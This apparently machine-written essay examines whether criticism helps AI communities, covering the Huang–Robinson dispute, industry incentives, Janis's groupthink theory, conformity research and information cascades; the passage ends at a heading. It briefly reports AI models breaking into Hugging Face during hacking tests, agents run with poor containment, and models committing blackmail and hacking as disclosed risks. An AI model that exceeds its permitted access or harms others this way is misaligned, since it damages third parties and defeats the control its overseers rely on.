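# Groupthink and productive criticism in the communities that build and promote AI

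## What the dispute is about and whom it concerns

The people who build AI systems also do much of the talking about what those systems can do and how dangerous they might become. Companies announce their own results, academics review one another's work, and investors pay campaigners to spread a view of where the technology is going. These people disagree about whether open criticism helps or hinders them. Their disagreement involves two ideas from outside the field. Groupthink, a term from the psychologist Irving Janis, is what happens when a group's wish for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of alternatives. Productive criticism is specific enough for someone to check and is made where the people responsible must answer it.

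Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the supplier of most of the chips used to train large AI models, has argued against the critics more bluntly than most. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reports that in January 2026 he complained on a podcast that 90% of the messaging about AI was pessimism and talk of the end of the world, and that "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". On this argument, pessimists bring about some of what they fear by driving away money that would have made AI better and safer. By September, Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*, he was also saying that forecasts of catastrophe rest on no research and could scare young people away from college. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* recounts that when Dario Amodei, the chief executive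 of Anthropic, proposed slowing the most advanced work, Huang called his concerns a "distraction".

David Robinson spoke for the other side in early October 2026, when he left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* quotes him as saying that the company's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". A company with that expectation has little reason to look for a problem it could not fix. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson was writing mainly about one employer. People draw a much broader claim from accounts like his, that a community which discusses only the exciting parts of its work cannot see its own failures, and that claim needs its own evidence.

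Huang and Robinson only partly disagree. Huang objects to public forecasts of extinction, and Robinson objects to the way a company handles its own hazards. Huang has also called safety "paramount" and said that the labs must shut if their experiments have become unsafe. The two men disagree about harm that has not happened yet. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang told a G20 audience that governments should regulate actual harm and leave hypothetical harm alone. Robinson wants AI companies to adopt the layered safeguards of airlines and nuclear plants before an accident shows they are needed.

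### How a model gets made, tested and sold

Training is the long automatic process that turns a blank program into a working AI model. It adjusts a vast number of values in the program little by little until the program predicts text well and then completes tasks well. Because developers do not write these abilities in by hand, they have to test a model to find out what it can do, and they can overestimate or underestimate its abilities.

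AI systems are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare one system with another. Researchers encounter this kind of scoring early. Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, describe a university data science course whose final project allowed any method and ranked students on a leaderboard by their score on hidden data. They write that to do well, they had to disregard what their methods might do to the people in the data. Benchmarks give critics something firm to check, but companies may also pursue high scores for their own purposes. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, discusses the hacking tests in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in the summer of 2026. He suggests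 that OpenAI may have wanted an impressive score before selling shares to the public, though he thinks the staff's beliefs about the future mattered more.

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases systems to customers in steps and fixes the problems that use reveals. In an NPR interview published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that this worked well for chatbots, which only answer questions. He worries about agents, which are models that take actions on computers and can do damage before anyone reads the output. The danger can also arise before release, since the attack on Hugging Face came out of a test.

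AI companies publish a system card with each major model, a report on the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the risks it found. Robinson led this work at OpenAI and oversaw the reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his team as the conduit between the people who build the models and the interested public. Outsiders rely heavily on these reports because they seldom see the tests themselves. But the company writes its own card and publishes it when it most wants the model to look good.

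### Who earns what, and from which claims

Academic machine-learning researchers earn standing from papers, and papers depend on results that colleagues recognise as progress. Raman and colleagues name "busyness", the demand for constant productivity and speed, as one obstacle to reflection. Their evidence is 16 hours of recorded discussion among themselves over six months. They are three graduate students who had already sought out critical work, so their account cannot show how common the experience is. It does offer a plausible explanation of how awkward questions can go unasked even when nobody forbids them, because researchers put deadlines first.

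Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They earn money by selling access to these models, and their revenue has grown very quickly. Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The labs also need a small number of specialists who are hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) notes that many of these companies began as idealistic research labs that prized openness, and that competition for the best researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These specialists can criticise their employers in public with a freedom rare elsewhere, though the employee protests of 2026 have also shown its limits.

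A lab can gain from talk of danger as well. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic after leaving over safety concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, and the company presents its caution as something that sets it apart from its rivals. How much danger it admits depends partly on the audience. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic listed 88 risks to the business and put misbehaviour by its own models first. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the document still plays the danger down, because it mentions possible human extinction only briefly and treats controlling AI as a routine problem, which makes Anthropic sound like a normal company. A company can be frank with investors about blackmail and hacking by its products while saying very little about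 the larger fear its founders discuss elsewhere.

Employees have a stake in all this through equity, or part-ownership of the company. Young technology companies often pay partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares later at a price set when the company grants the options. This saves cash, attracts recruits and rewards people who help the company grow. Anthropic's option holders could buy shares at an average of $2.91, and the company planned to sell shares to the public in November at $70 to $78, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). At the middle of that range, an average option was worth about $71. After trading began, Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gave the reported value of all staff holdings as $232 billion, for roughly 5,300 people.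 The prospectus does not show how the stock is divided among them.

Employees other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the annual results, so much of this wealth moves with the share price for months. An employee who persuades the public that the company's models are disappointing or dangerous may make himself poorer, though it is hard to say how many people this keeps quiet. Anthropic seems aware of the problem. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Equity can also make it easier to speak out, since someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign.

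Investors and advocates spend money to influence the dispute. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, and its two founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules which "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, which OpenAI says they did in a personal capacity. Reuters also notes that federal requirements could cut profits by slowing new models. Lab money supports the other side too. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) links Anthropic to Public First, a network that backs stricter rules. Some advocates act from conviction as much as profit. Self-described accelerationists fear that AI is moving too slowly and that regulation will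 stifle it.

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and many of them work inside the labs. Their salaries and stock come from AI's commercial success, while their field becomes more important as AI becomes more dangerous. Like the sales department, they benefit if people believe that AI is about to become extraordinarily powerful. A lab may therefore have plenty of people with a reason to say that its product is dangerous and rather few with a reason to say that it is overrated. People who think AI is overrated more often write from outside the labs, for audiences who want to read skeptical views.

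Huang says that the executives who warn of catastrophe must have "ulterior reasons". Hong points out that Nvidia sells more chips when AI development goes at full speed, and would also sell more if there were a rush to buy security against rogue agents. Nearly everyone in the dispute has an interest in the outcome, so pointing to one doesn't settle who is right.

### Criticism of capabilities and criticism of risks

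Criticism of capabilities is the claim that a system does not do what people say it does. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 set benchmark records when it was released in 2025, yet many users felt it was a step backward in daily work, as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes. Criticism of risks is the claim that a system, or the way a company builds it, could cause harm. Robinson criticises risks when charging that labs run powerful agents without the kind of safeguards an airport has, and takes for granted that the agents work.

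Newport criticises AI companies over both capabilities and risks in the same essay. He denies that OpenAI or Anthropic can build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), writing, "We have no idea how to create such machines." He also accuses the labs of negligence because, in his view, the pursuit of superintelligence led OpenAI to remove restrictions from its agents and run them with poor containment. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would reject Newport's first claim and accept much of the second. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Pachocki expects broad progress and wants powerful AI for defence, but warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

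The people who promote AI and the people who warn about it overlap. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Two years later Altman published a blog post arguing that AI is all upside, as Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reads it. Amodei has written one essay about the good that AI could do and another, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about whether humanity is mature enough to survive it.

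People often confuse the two criticisms, in both directions. After GPT-5 disappointed its users, accelerationists saw a new chance to argue against caution, as though a weaker product meant a safer one. But as Newport's essay shows, a system can fall well short of superintelligence and still break into other people's computers. A disappointing model in 2025 was also poor evidence about the models of 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic, criticises the opposite error in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that people who feared AI accepted the industry's hype without checking it, and so sped up what they wanted to slow.

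Doubts about what a system can do today are also easier to settle than warnings about harms that have never occurred, because one can usually run a test. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, recently put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%. Huang objected that the figure has no basis in research, and Hinton more or less agrees, since he told CNN that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". But Huang had himself put the chance that the world ends in 2030 at 0%. A low figure is easier to defend for a near date, but if the evidence is too thin to support Hinton's estimate, it is not obvious what supports Huang's zero.

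### Three questions inside one

"Does criticism help?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question in dispute is whether groups make better decisions when they hear objections. Psychologists can study this in the laboratory by giving groups a problem with a known best answer and varying who disagrees and how.

One question in dispute is whether criticism speeds or slows invention. Huang says it slows it down. Experiments on small groups are of little use in answering this, so the evidence has to come from the history of the field, specifically where money and talented people went after a wave of criticism, and what researchers did once somebody showed that a celebrated result meant much less than it seemed to.

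Robinson plainly thinks that more criticism would prevent harm. Whether criticism does prevent harm is probably the hardest of the three questions to answer, because a prevented accident leaves little trace, while an accident that followed an ignored warning becomes famous. Counting the famous cases without also counting the warnings that came to nothing would make critics look more far-sighted than they are.

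Criticism can help with one aim and hinder another. An objection that delays a risky launch may improve the decision but slow invention. An audit that exposes a flawed benchmark may speed up research by saving researchers from a dead end, and someone worried about AI might not welcome the faster progress. Huang argues that AI becomes less safe when investors are frightened off. For that to hold, enough of the lost money would have to have gone into safety to outweigh any hazards the rest would have funded. He gives no figures for either.

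## Groupthink: what Janis claimed and what the tests found

Janis, who worked at Yale, wanted to explain how capable advisers to American presidents agreed on plans that failed badly. He introduced groupthink in a 1971 magazine article and set out the theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), which he revised in 1982. He chose the word to echo George Orwell's "doublethink" and meant it to sound unpleasant. Janis used it for a specific series of causes and effects inside a small group that has to make a hard decision, though people now use it for almost any agreement they dislike. Because he spelled out the series, other psychologists could test each step.

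### Janis's chain of causes

Janis thought that groupthink could only happen in a cohesive group, one whose members like each other and value belonging to it. He did not think cohesion was enough to cause it, so he looked for two further conditions. The first was structural faults in the group. It might be cut off from outside advice, its leader might push a favourite option, it might have no habit of working through choices methodically, or its members might have similar backgrounds and views. The second was stress. The group might face a threat and see little hope of a better answer than the leader's, or recent failures might have shaken its members' confidence.

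Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, trace the psychology behind groupthink to Janis's work with Leon Mann on how individuals handle frightening choices. People under that strain often stop looking for information, twist the meaning of warnings and make excuses for the option they already favour. Janis saw groupthink as the collective version, in which members reassure themselves by agreeing and eventually want agreement more than they want to know whether the plan will work.

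He expected this to produce eight symptoms. Members believe that the group cannot fail and that its cause is plainly moral. Together they explain away warnings, and they see their opponents as weak or stupid. They keep their own doubts quiet, take one another's silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who does object. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the rest.

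The group then makes its decision badly in seven ways that an observer could, in principle, record. It considers few options and few of its own objectives. It gathers little information and favours information that supports its plan. It does not reconsider the plan when new risks appear or return to the options it rejected, and it does not prepare for failure. These failings make success unlikely, though Janis did not say it was impossible.

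The Bay of Pigs was Janis's leading example. In April 1961 a force of Cuban exiles backed by the CIA landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Castro's army defeated it within days. President Kennedy had inherited the plan from the previous administration. On Janis's account, his advisers accepted the CIA's assumptions that Castro's air force was ineffective and his army weak, without examining either. Senator William Fulbright objected without success. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, had serious doubts but played them down.

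Janis's contrasting case was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when much the same people had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. This time Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his opinion would not settle the matter. He brought in outside experts, split the advisers into smaller groups and encouraged them to discuss the problem with people they trusted in their own departments. The group chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

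The comparison is a good one because the group was about as close-knit in 1962 as in 1961. It was surely under more stress, but Kennedy had changed his own behaviour as leader and the procedure for the discussion. If the two cases tell us anything about causes, they suggest that the structural faults mattered more than cohesion, the condition Janis himself thought most important.

Both accounts have since needed some revision. The psychologist Clark McCauley argued in 1989 that the missile crisis involved two decisions. The advisers agreed very quickly that they needed a tough military response, and deliberated carefully only about what form it should take. The first decision looks rather like groupthink. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs with evidence Janis did not have. He argued that Kennedy had sought more outside advice than Janis supposed and had relied mainly on his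 own reading of the situation. If so, the group mattered less than the theory requires.

### Structural faults against cohesion

*Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and three colleagues, 1992) reports the most thorough test on historical cases. It covers the seven cases that Janis had analysed and three more that he had suggested might involve groupthink. For each case, judges used a Q-sort, arranging a fixed set of statements about the group from most to least typical of it, based on how the main books and articles portrayed the group. The researchers then compared the resulting profiles with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful, or "vigilant", decision-making.

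The results supported Janis's classification of his own seven cases. Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which tried to appease Nazi Germany, also fitted the groupthink profile. The American military's attempts to rescue the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the hostages in Iran in 1980 did not. The researchers also estimated the strength of each link in the chain. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, reports that the links from structural faults to agreement-seeking, from agreement-seeking to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to defective decisions were all strong, while the links from cohesion and from stress were weak. Ten cases are few for an analysis of this kind, and the judges depended on historians who knew how each case had ended.

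McCauley's reanalysis gave a similar picture. The best predictors of groupthink in the eight decisions he studied were insulation, a leader who promoted a solution, and members who were alike. All eight groups were cohesive but only six showed groupthink, so cohesion did not distinguish the groups that showed it from those that didn't. This does not strictly refute Janis, who had said that cohesion was necessary, not that it was sufficient. A group that fell into groupthink without being cohesive would refute him.

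The Watergate cover-up may be such a case. Bertram Raven studied the relations among President Nixon's advisers and concluded that they were not especially fond of one another but were held together by loyalty to Nixon and the wish to belong. Janis replied that Raven had looked at twelve people, while a core of five who did get along made the crucial decisions. Janis may have been right, but if a theorist can redefine the group after an awkward finding, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

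Experiments avoid this difficulty, since the researcher decides who is in the group and what varies. Matie Flowers (1977) gave teams of undergraduates a crisis over a school staff member to resolve. She trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite ideas. Some teams were made up of people who knew each other, and others of strangers. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members knew each other made no difference, and Flowers suggested that dropping cohesion might improve Janis's theory.

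Later experiments mostly produced results like hers. Esser's review covers eleven laboratory studies, and in several of them members of cohesive groups censored themselves less, the reverse of what Janis expected, perhaps because it is easier to disagree with people one knows. Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine experiments in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although cohesion seemed to do harm in large groups when it was based on personal liking. A defender of Janis could fairly object that the experiments created only weak cohesion. In one study, the researcher formed "cohesive" groups by telling students that he had chosen them to be compatible, which is a much weaker bond than the loyalty inside a president's inner circle.

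The evidence on leadership is better. *Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001) found that groups whose leaders promoted a preferred solution showed more symptoms of groupthink and discussed fewer facts. Choosing members who were prone to conform had no effect, which suggests that a leader's conduct matters more than members' inclination to conform. In an experiment by Carrie Leana, groups with directive leaders tended to accept the leader's solution, but the members agreed with it less in private, so the apparent consensus was partly false. A leader can also be directive by insisting on a thorough procedure, and *A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making Can Be Both Virtue and Vice* (Peterson, 1997) draws on experiments and political leaders' groups to argue that directiveness can help or hurt.

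Procedure matters as well, though the evidence is thinner. Three of the four relevant experiments in Esser's review gave some support to the idea that poor procedures make things worse. In one of them, groups that had to decide unanimously made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Marceline Kroon and colleagues (1991) had people play prison administrators dealing with a riot, and told some of them that they would have to answer for their decisions. Those groups found it harder to agree, took fewer risks and made better decisions.

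### The chain as a whole

Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model*, made the most complete attempt to test Janis's whole model. He formed 64 groups of four people, filmed their discussions and coded the recordings for all 24 variables in the model. He confirmed two of the 23 relationships that Janis had predicted. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, adds that seven of the others were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

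With 23 tests at the usual threshold, about one would be significant by chance, so the two confirmations are weak evidence for the theory. The seven reversals are a bigger problem for Janis, because they suggest that the experiment could detect effects and that many of them were opposite to his predictions. Park drew the milder conclusion that the predictions were "only partially correct". Park's groups were strangers who met for the experiment, whereas Janis had written about established groups with a great deal at stake. The study therefore cannot rule out that the chain works as Janis described in a group such as a cabinet, but the only evidence that it does comes from reading histories.

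Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. They point out that few of the experiments produced bad decisions, which are the reason to worry about groupthink. Directive leaders narrowed the discussion, but their groups often decided about as well as others. In one experiment, Turner, Pratkanis and two colleagues did get poor decisions from cohesive groups under threat. They had warned the members that if they did badly, a video of their performance would be shown in training classes. Groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, though, which Janis's theory does not predict.

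The eight symptoms also don't seem to belong together. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees in 30 company teams, each of which had been through a crisis in the past year. They asked about six of the symptoms and found that the answers fell into two sets. The first was pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and shared rationalising, and teams that reported more of these also reported more defects in their decision-making (a correlation of 0.44). The second was the belief that the group was moral, united and unbeatable, and teams with more of this belief reported fewer defects and better performance (a correlation of 0.47).

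The second result is tentative, because the measure of group belief was not very reliable and team members rated their own teams' performance. A team that has come through a crisis will probably remember itself as united and confident. Still, the split makes sense, because confidence and team spirit may help people carry out a decision, a stage Janis's theory leaves out, while suppressing objections is bad for making one. This matters for judging AI companies, because outsiders can see high morale and a sense of mission more easily than suppressed objections.

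Robert Baron went furthest in rejecting Janis's causal chain. In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), he argued that Janis's starting conditions are not needed to produce the symptoms and often do not even strengthen them. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, cites him for the view that groupthink occurs in far more settings than Janis thought. Baron accepted that groups press their members to agree and that members hold back, but he thought this happens nearly everywhere, even in ordinary groups with little at stake. That makes groupthink a much poorer explanation of disasters, since a habit that most groups share cannot by itself account for why a few of them failed.

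### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Janis started with fiascos and looked for what had gone wrong in the groups responsible. Suppose 80 of 100 decisions turn out well and 20 turn out badly, and three-quarters of the groups in each set suppressed doubts. Someone who studies only the 20 failures will find suppressed doubts in 15 of them and may well conclude that this caused the failures. But 60 of the 80 successes would have had suppressed doubts too, so suppressing them would have made no difference. Janis did include two successes for comparison, but that is a small sample, and he chose them for their outcomes too.

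Knowing the outcome also changes how people describe what happened. The same planners seem confident if their bold plan works and seem to have had an illusion of invulnerability if it fails. Participants remember their doubts better after a disaster. Hindsight affects analysts too. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer, who coded the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, conceded that they had no comparison group. Aldag and Fuller objected that the pair had counted growing agreement before the launch as a sign of groupthink, when any group that reaches a decision will converge on it.

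In both rescues in Tetlock and Peterson's study, the policymakers showed many more signs of vigilance than of groupthink, yet the operations went badly. Good procedure improves the odds of success but doesn't guarantee it, because luck and execution also matter. Choi and Kim contrast the failed rescue in Iran with Israel's successful raid at Entebbe in 1976, whose planners could have ended up with a very different reputation if a few things had gone wrong that night.

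Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) came closest to solving this. They scored 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973 separately for the seven defects in decision-making, for how well the outcome served American interests and for its effect on international conflict. More defects went with worse outcomes. Because the sample included both successes and failures, this supports the last step in Janis's theory, from poor decision-making to poor outcomes. The study does not show that the wish for agreement caused the defects, since groups can also decide carelessly because they are tired, rushed or badly informed. In Choi and Kim's company teams, the link between defects and outcomes was weak and statistically insignificant.

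### When the word fits

Psychologists disagree about how much of Janis's theory should survive. Aldag and Fuller think it has outlived its usefulness. Aldag writes that its vitality comes from faith and from making sense of events afterwards, and he, Turner and Pratkanis all find it ironic that people accepted a theory of uncritical agreement so uncritically. Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory and valued the research for the ideas it had prompted. Part of the disagreement is about what would confirm the theory. Janis wrote in 1989 that a case had to show practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions that produce them and the defects that follow. Very few cases meet that standard. Esser has defended a looser one, comparing groupthink to a medical syndrome that a doctor can recognise without every sign. But if the standard is too loose, any bad decision will count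 as groupthink. Aldag points out that some writers use the word for whatever comes before a poor outcome, which makes it useless as an explanation.

A usable test should fall between these and rely on the links supported by evidence. Someone who says an AI lab suffers from groupthink should be able to point to the following.

1. A particular group made a particular decision. A company's leadership deciding whether to release a model qualifies. "The AI community" does not, because it never decides anything together.
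2. Before the decision, the leader had made a preference known, outsiders had no way to challenge it, or no procedure obliged the group to compare options.
3. Members had doubts or contrary evidence and kept quiet, or spoke up and met pressure to stop. The best evidence is private messages, drafts and test reports from before anyone knew the outcome.
4. The group skipped work that it could have done. It considered no serious alternative, set aside results that did not fit or made no plan for failure.
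5. These things are less common in comparable decisions that went well.

The last item is the hardest to supply, and critics of AI companies will seldom have the records for it. They can still use the third item alone to support a narrower charge, such as that managers discouraged objections to a certain launch. Aldag accepts the loose use of "groupthink" to mean too much concern for agreement, as long as people don't treat evidence of this as validating Janis's whole model. David Robinson's complaint about optimism at OpenAI would, if accurate, match one symptom, the illusion of invulnerability, and by Janis's own standard that is a reason to investigate.

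The optimism of an AI lab may also differ from the groupthink Janis described. Paul 't Hart, a Dutch political scientist, distinguished groups that close ranks because they dread failure from groups that do so because they see a chance of great success. An AI company with a promising model seems more like the second kind, which is recklessly confident, than like an anxious cabinet in a crisis. Its optimism may also be harder to correct. Kroon, 't Hart and their colleague expected that holding members accountable for a decision would restrain a frightened group but do little to restrain an overoptimistic one. As far as Esser's review shows, nobody had tested this.

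Groupthink has to be looked for differently in a research field, which has no chairman and holds no vote. One could compare what its members write in anonymous surveys with what they publish, and look at whether journals and conferences accept well-made papers with unwelcome results and whether anyone can get funding to try to refute a leading idea. If most people in a field privately doubt a claim that they all repeat in print, something is wrong, whether or not groupthink is the best name for it.

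Outsiders who know only that a group agrees can infer little about why, because agreement has many possible causes. The evidence may be strong. People who disagree may have left or never joined. Lab employees may hold stock that is worth more if the optimists are right. Members may be copying one another or hiding their doubts for fear of the consequences, and neither requires the warm, self-deceiving unity that Janis described.

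Climate science shows how the test works on a field with a strong consensus. Aldag's list of things that writers have blamed on groupthink includes climate science, which a 2019 article in a physicians' journal treated as a conspiracy. Nearly all climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. But they work in many countries for competing institutions, no single leader announces the answer in advance, and they rely on thermometers, ocean measurements and satellites that can each be wrong in different ways.

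Climate scientists have also had to deal with contrary evidence. In the 1990s, a satellite record that John Christy and Roy Spencer compiled at the University of Alabama in Huntsville showed almost no warming in the lower atmosphere. They published it, and other researchers spent years checking it. Those researchers found errors, including one caused by the satellites slowly losing height, and the corrected record shows warming too. A field protecting its agreement could have ignored the result or kept it out of the journals.

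Climate scientists may still feel pressure to agree. Some dissenters say that colleagues have treated them badly, and they may be right, since a group can mistreat its critics and still be correct about the evidence. Even when a consensus is sound, groupthink could affect smaller decisions made in its name. A committee with a forceful chairman that drafts a summary for governments in a few days, behind closed doors, is the kind of group Janis wrote about, but whether it fell into groupthink would depend on what happened in its meetings.

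## Why people stay silent when they are not deluded

In groupthink, members of a group convince themselves that their plan is sound. But a group can look just as united when nobody in it is deluded. Some members may see a flaw in the plan and decide not to mention it. Others may reasonably trust their colleagues' choices over their own evidence. An outsider who hears only the agreement cannot tell which of these is happening, and may choose an ineffective remedy.

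### Conformity

Conformity means changing what one says or believes to match the group. The classic experiment, reported in Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), tested male students at three American colleges. Each student sat with seven to nine people who were working for Asch, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer, off by at least three-quarters of an inch, and the student answered after hearing nearly all of them.

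The 123 subjects gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those rounds, while students who judged the lines alone were wrong 0.7% of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in, and slightly more than a quarter gave in on eight or more of the 12 rounds. Most answers were correct, and Asch thought that people's capacity to resist a group deserved as much study as their submission to it.

In a smaller follow-up, 14 students heard the others speak but wrote their own answers down. Errors fell to 12.5%, and when the majority picked the most extreme wrong line, nobody followed it. The students had the same evidence as before, from their eyes and from the group, and the main change was that they no longer had to contradict the others aloud. This gap between what people say in front of a group and what they say in private is the telltale sign of conformity. The written answers were not fully private,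 though, because all but one of the students assumed that Asch would compare them with the group's.

The result has held up well. When Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 44 close replications, the average error rate was 25%. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with about 200 students in Bern in 2021 and got 33%. Paying a Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered the rate to 25%. They also tested political questions, with the planted members answering first. 72% of subjects agreed that Swiss trade unions should have more power when the group said so, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. A forecast about AI is more like these questions than like comparing the lengths of lines, since nobody can settle it by looking.

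Paying people to be accurate does not always make them conform less. In a 1996 experiment that Franzen and Mader review, Robert Baron, the critic of Janis's causal chain, and two colleagues gave people eyewitness tasks and offered some of them $20 for doing well. The prize cut conformity by about half on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones. The study was small, but the pattern makes sense if people who badly want to be right and cannot trust their own eyes treat the group's answers as evidence. It is similarly hard to judge whether a new training method will keep working at ten times the scale, and a researcher with a lot riding on the answer may rely more on colleagues' opinions.

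### Information cascades

A whole group can go wrong even when its members sensibly treat each other's choices as evidence. In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, illustrate this with their own submission to a journal. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper will lean towards rejecting it too, and one who learns of two rejections will lean further, though neither earlier referee was sure.

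Their simplest model can be worked through by hand. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back a new approach to AI, which is as likely to be good as bad. Each studies it privately and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. Each can see earlier investors' decisions but not the impressions behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose also that the approach is in fact good.

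Ann decides first and has only her own impression, so she invests with probability 0.7. Bob can work out Ann's impression from her decision. If she invested and his impression is also favourable, he invests. If his is unfavourable, it cancels hers and he tosses the coin. He reasons the same way if she declined. This gives three possible outcomes after two people:

- Both invest, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595.
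- Both decline, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195.
- They disagree, with probability 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21.

Suppose that Ann and Bob have both invested and that Carol, the next to decide, has an unfavourable impression. She knows that Ann's impression was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Weighing all three, she puts the chance that the approach is good at (0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7), or about 57%. So she invests despite her own impression, which is the right choice given what she knows. But she would have invested whatever her impression was, so Dan learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as Carol and invests too, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had both declined, the same reasoning would lead everyone after them to decline, even if the approach were good.

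If Ann and Bob disagree, their impressions cancel and Carol chooses as though she were first. The chance that ten people pass without a cascade is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%, so nearly every sequence ends in a cascade. About 25% of cascades settle on the wrong choice (0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595)).

Ann, on her own, is right 70% of the time. The thousandth investor, who can learn from all the earlier ones, is right about 75% of the time. If 101 investors had revealed their impressions and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about once in 77,000 tries. The group wasted nearly all of its information because its members shared their decisions without their reasons.

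Cascades are fragile, which helps distinguish them from conformity. People who fear disapproval feel more pressure as the majority grows. A cascade that a million people have joined still rests on the impressions of one or two, and a public report slightly less reliable than a single investor's impression is enough to make the next person think for herself. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when impressions are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. With an average of ten public reports along the way, that rises to 98%. So one sign of a cascade is agreement that collapses after modest news. Another is that people explain their choice mostly by saying who else has made it.

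Leaders make the problem worse. If Ann is even slightly better informed than the rest, Bob does best to copy her regardless of his own evidence, so everyone's choice depends on her impression alone. Everyone after Bob would be better off if Ann were slightly less reliable than they are, because Bob would then use his own evidence. A group may therefore do better if its least expert members commit themselves first, though groups seldom arrange this on their own.

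Professionals do copy one another in this way. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals. Venture capital probably fits the model better than science, because investors can see who has joined a funding round but not their rivals' analysis, whereas researchers publish their reasons. But researchers see far more of one another's successes than of their failed experiments, so a popular method can look better than the full record would justify.

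### Copied bets in AI

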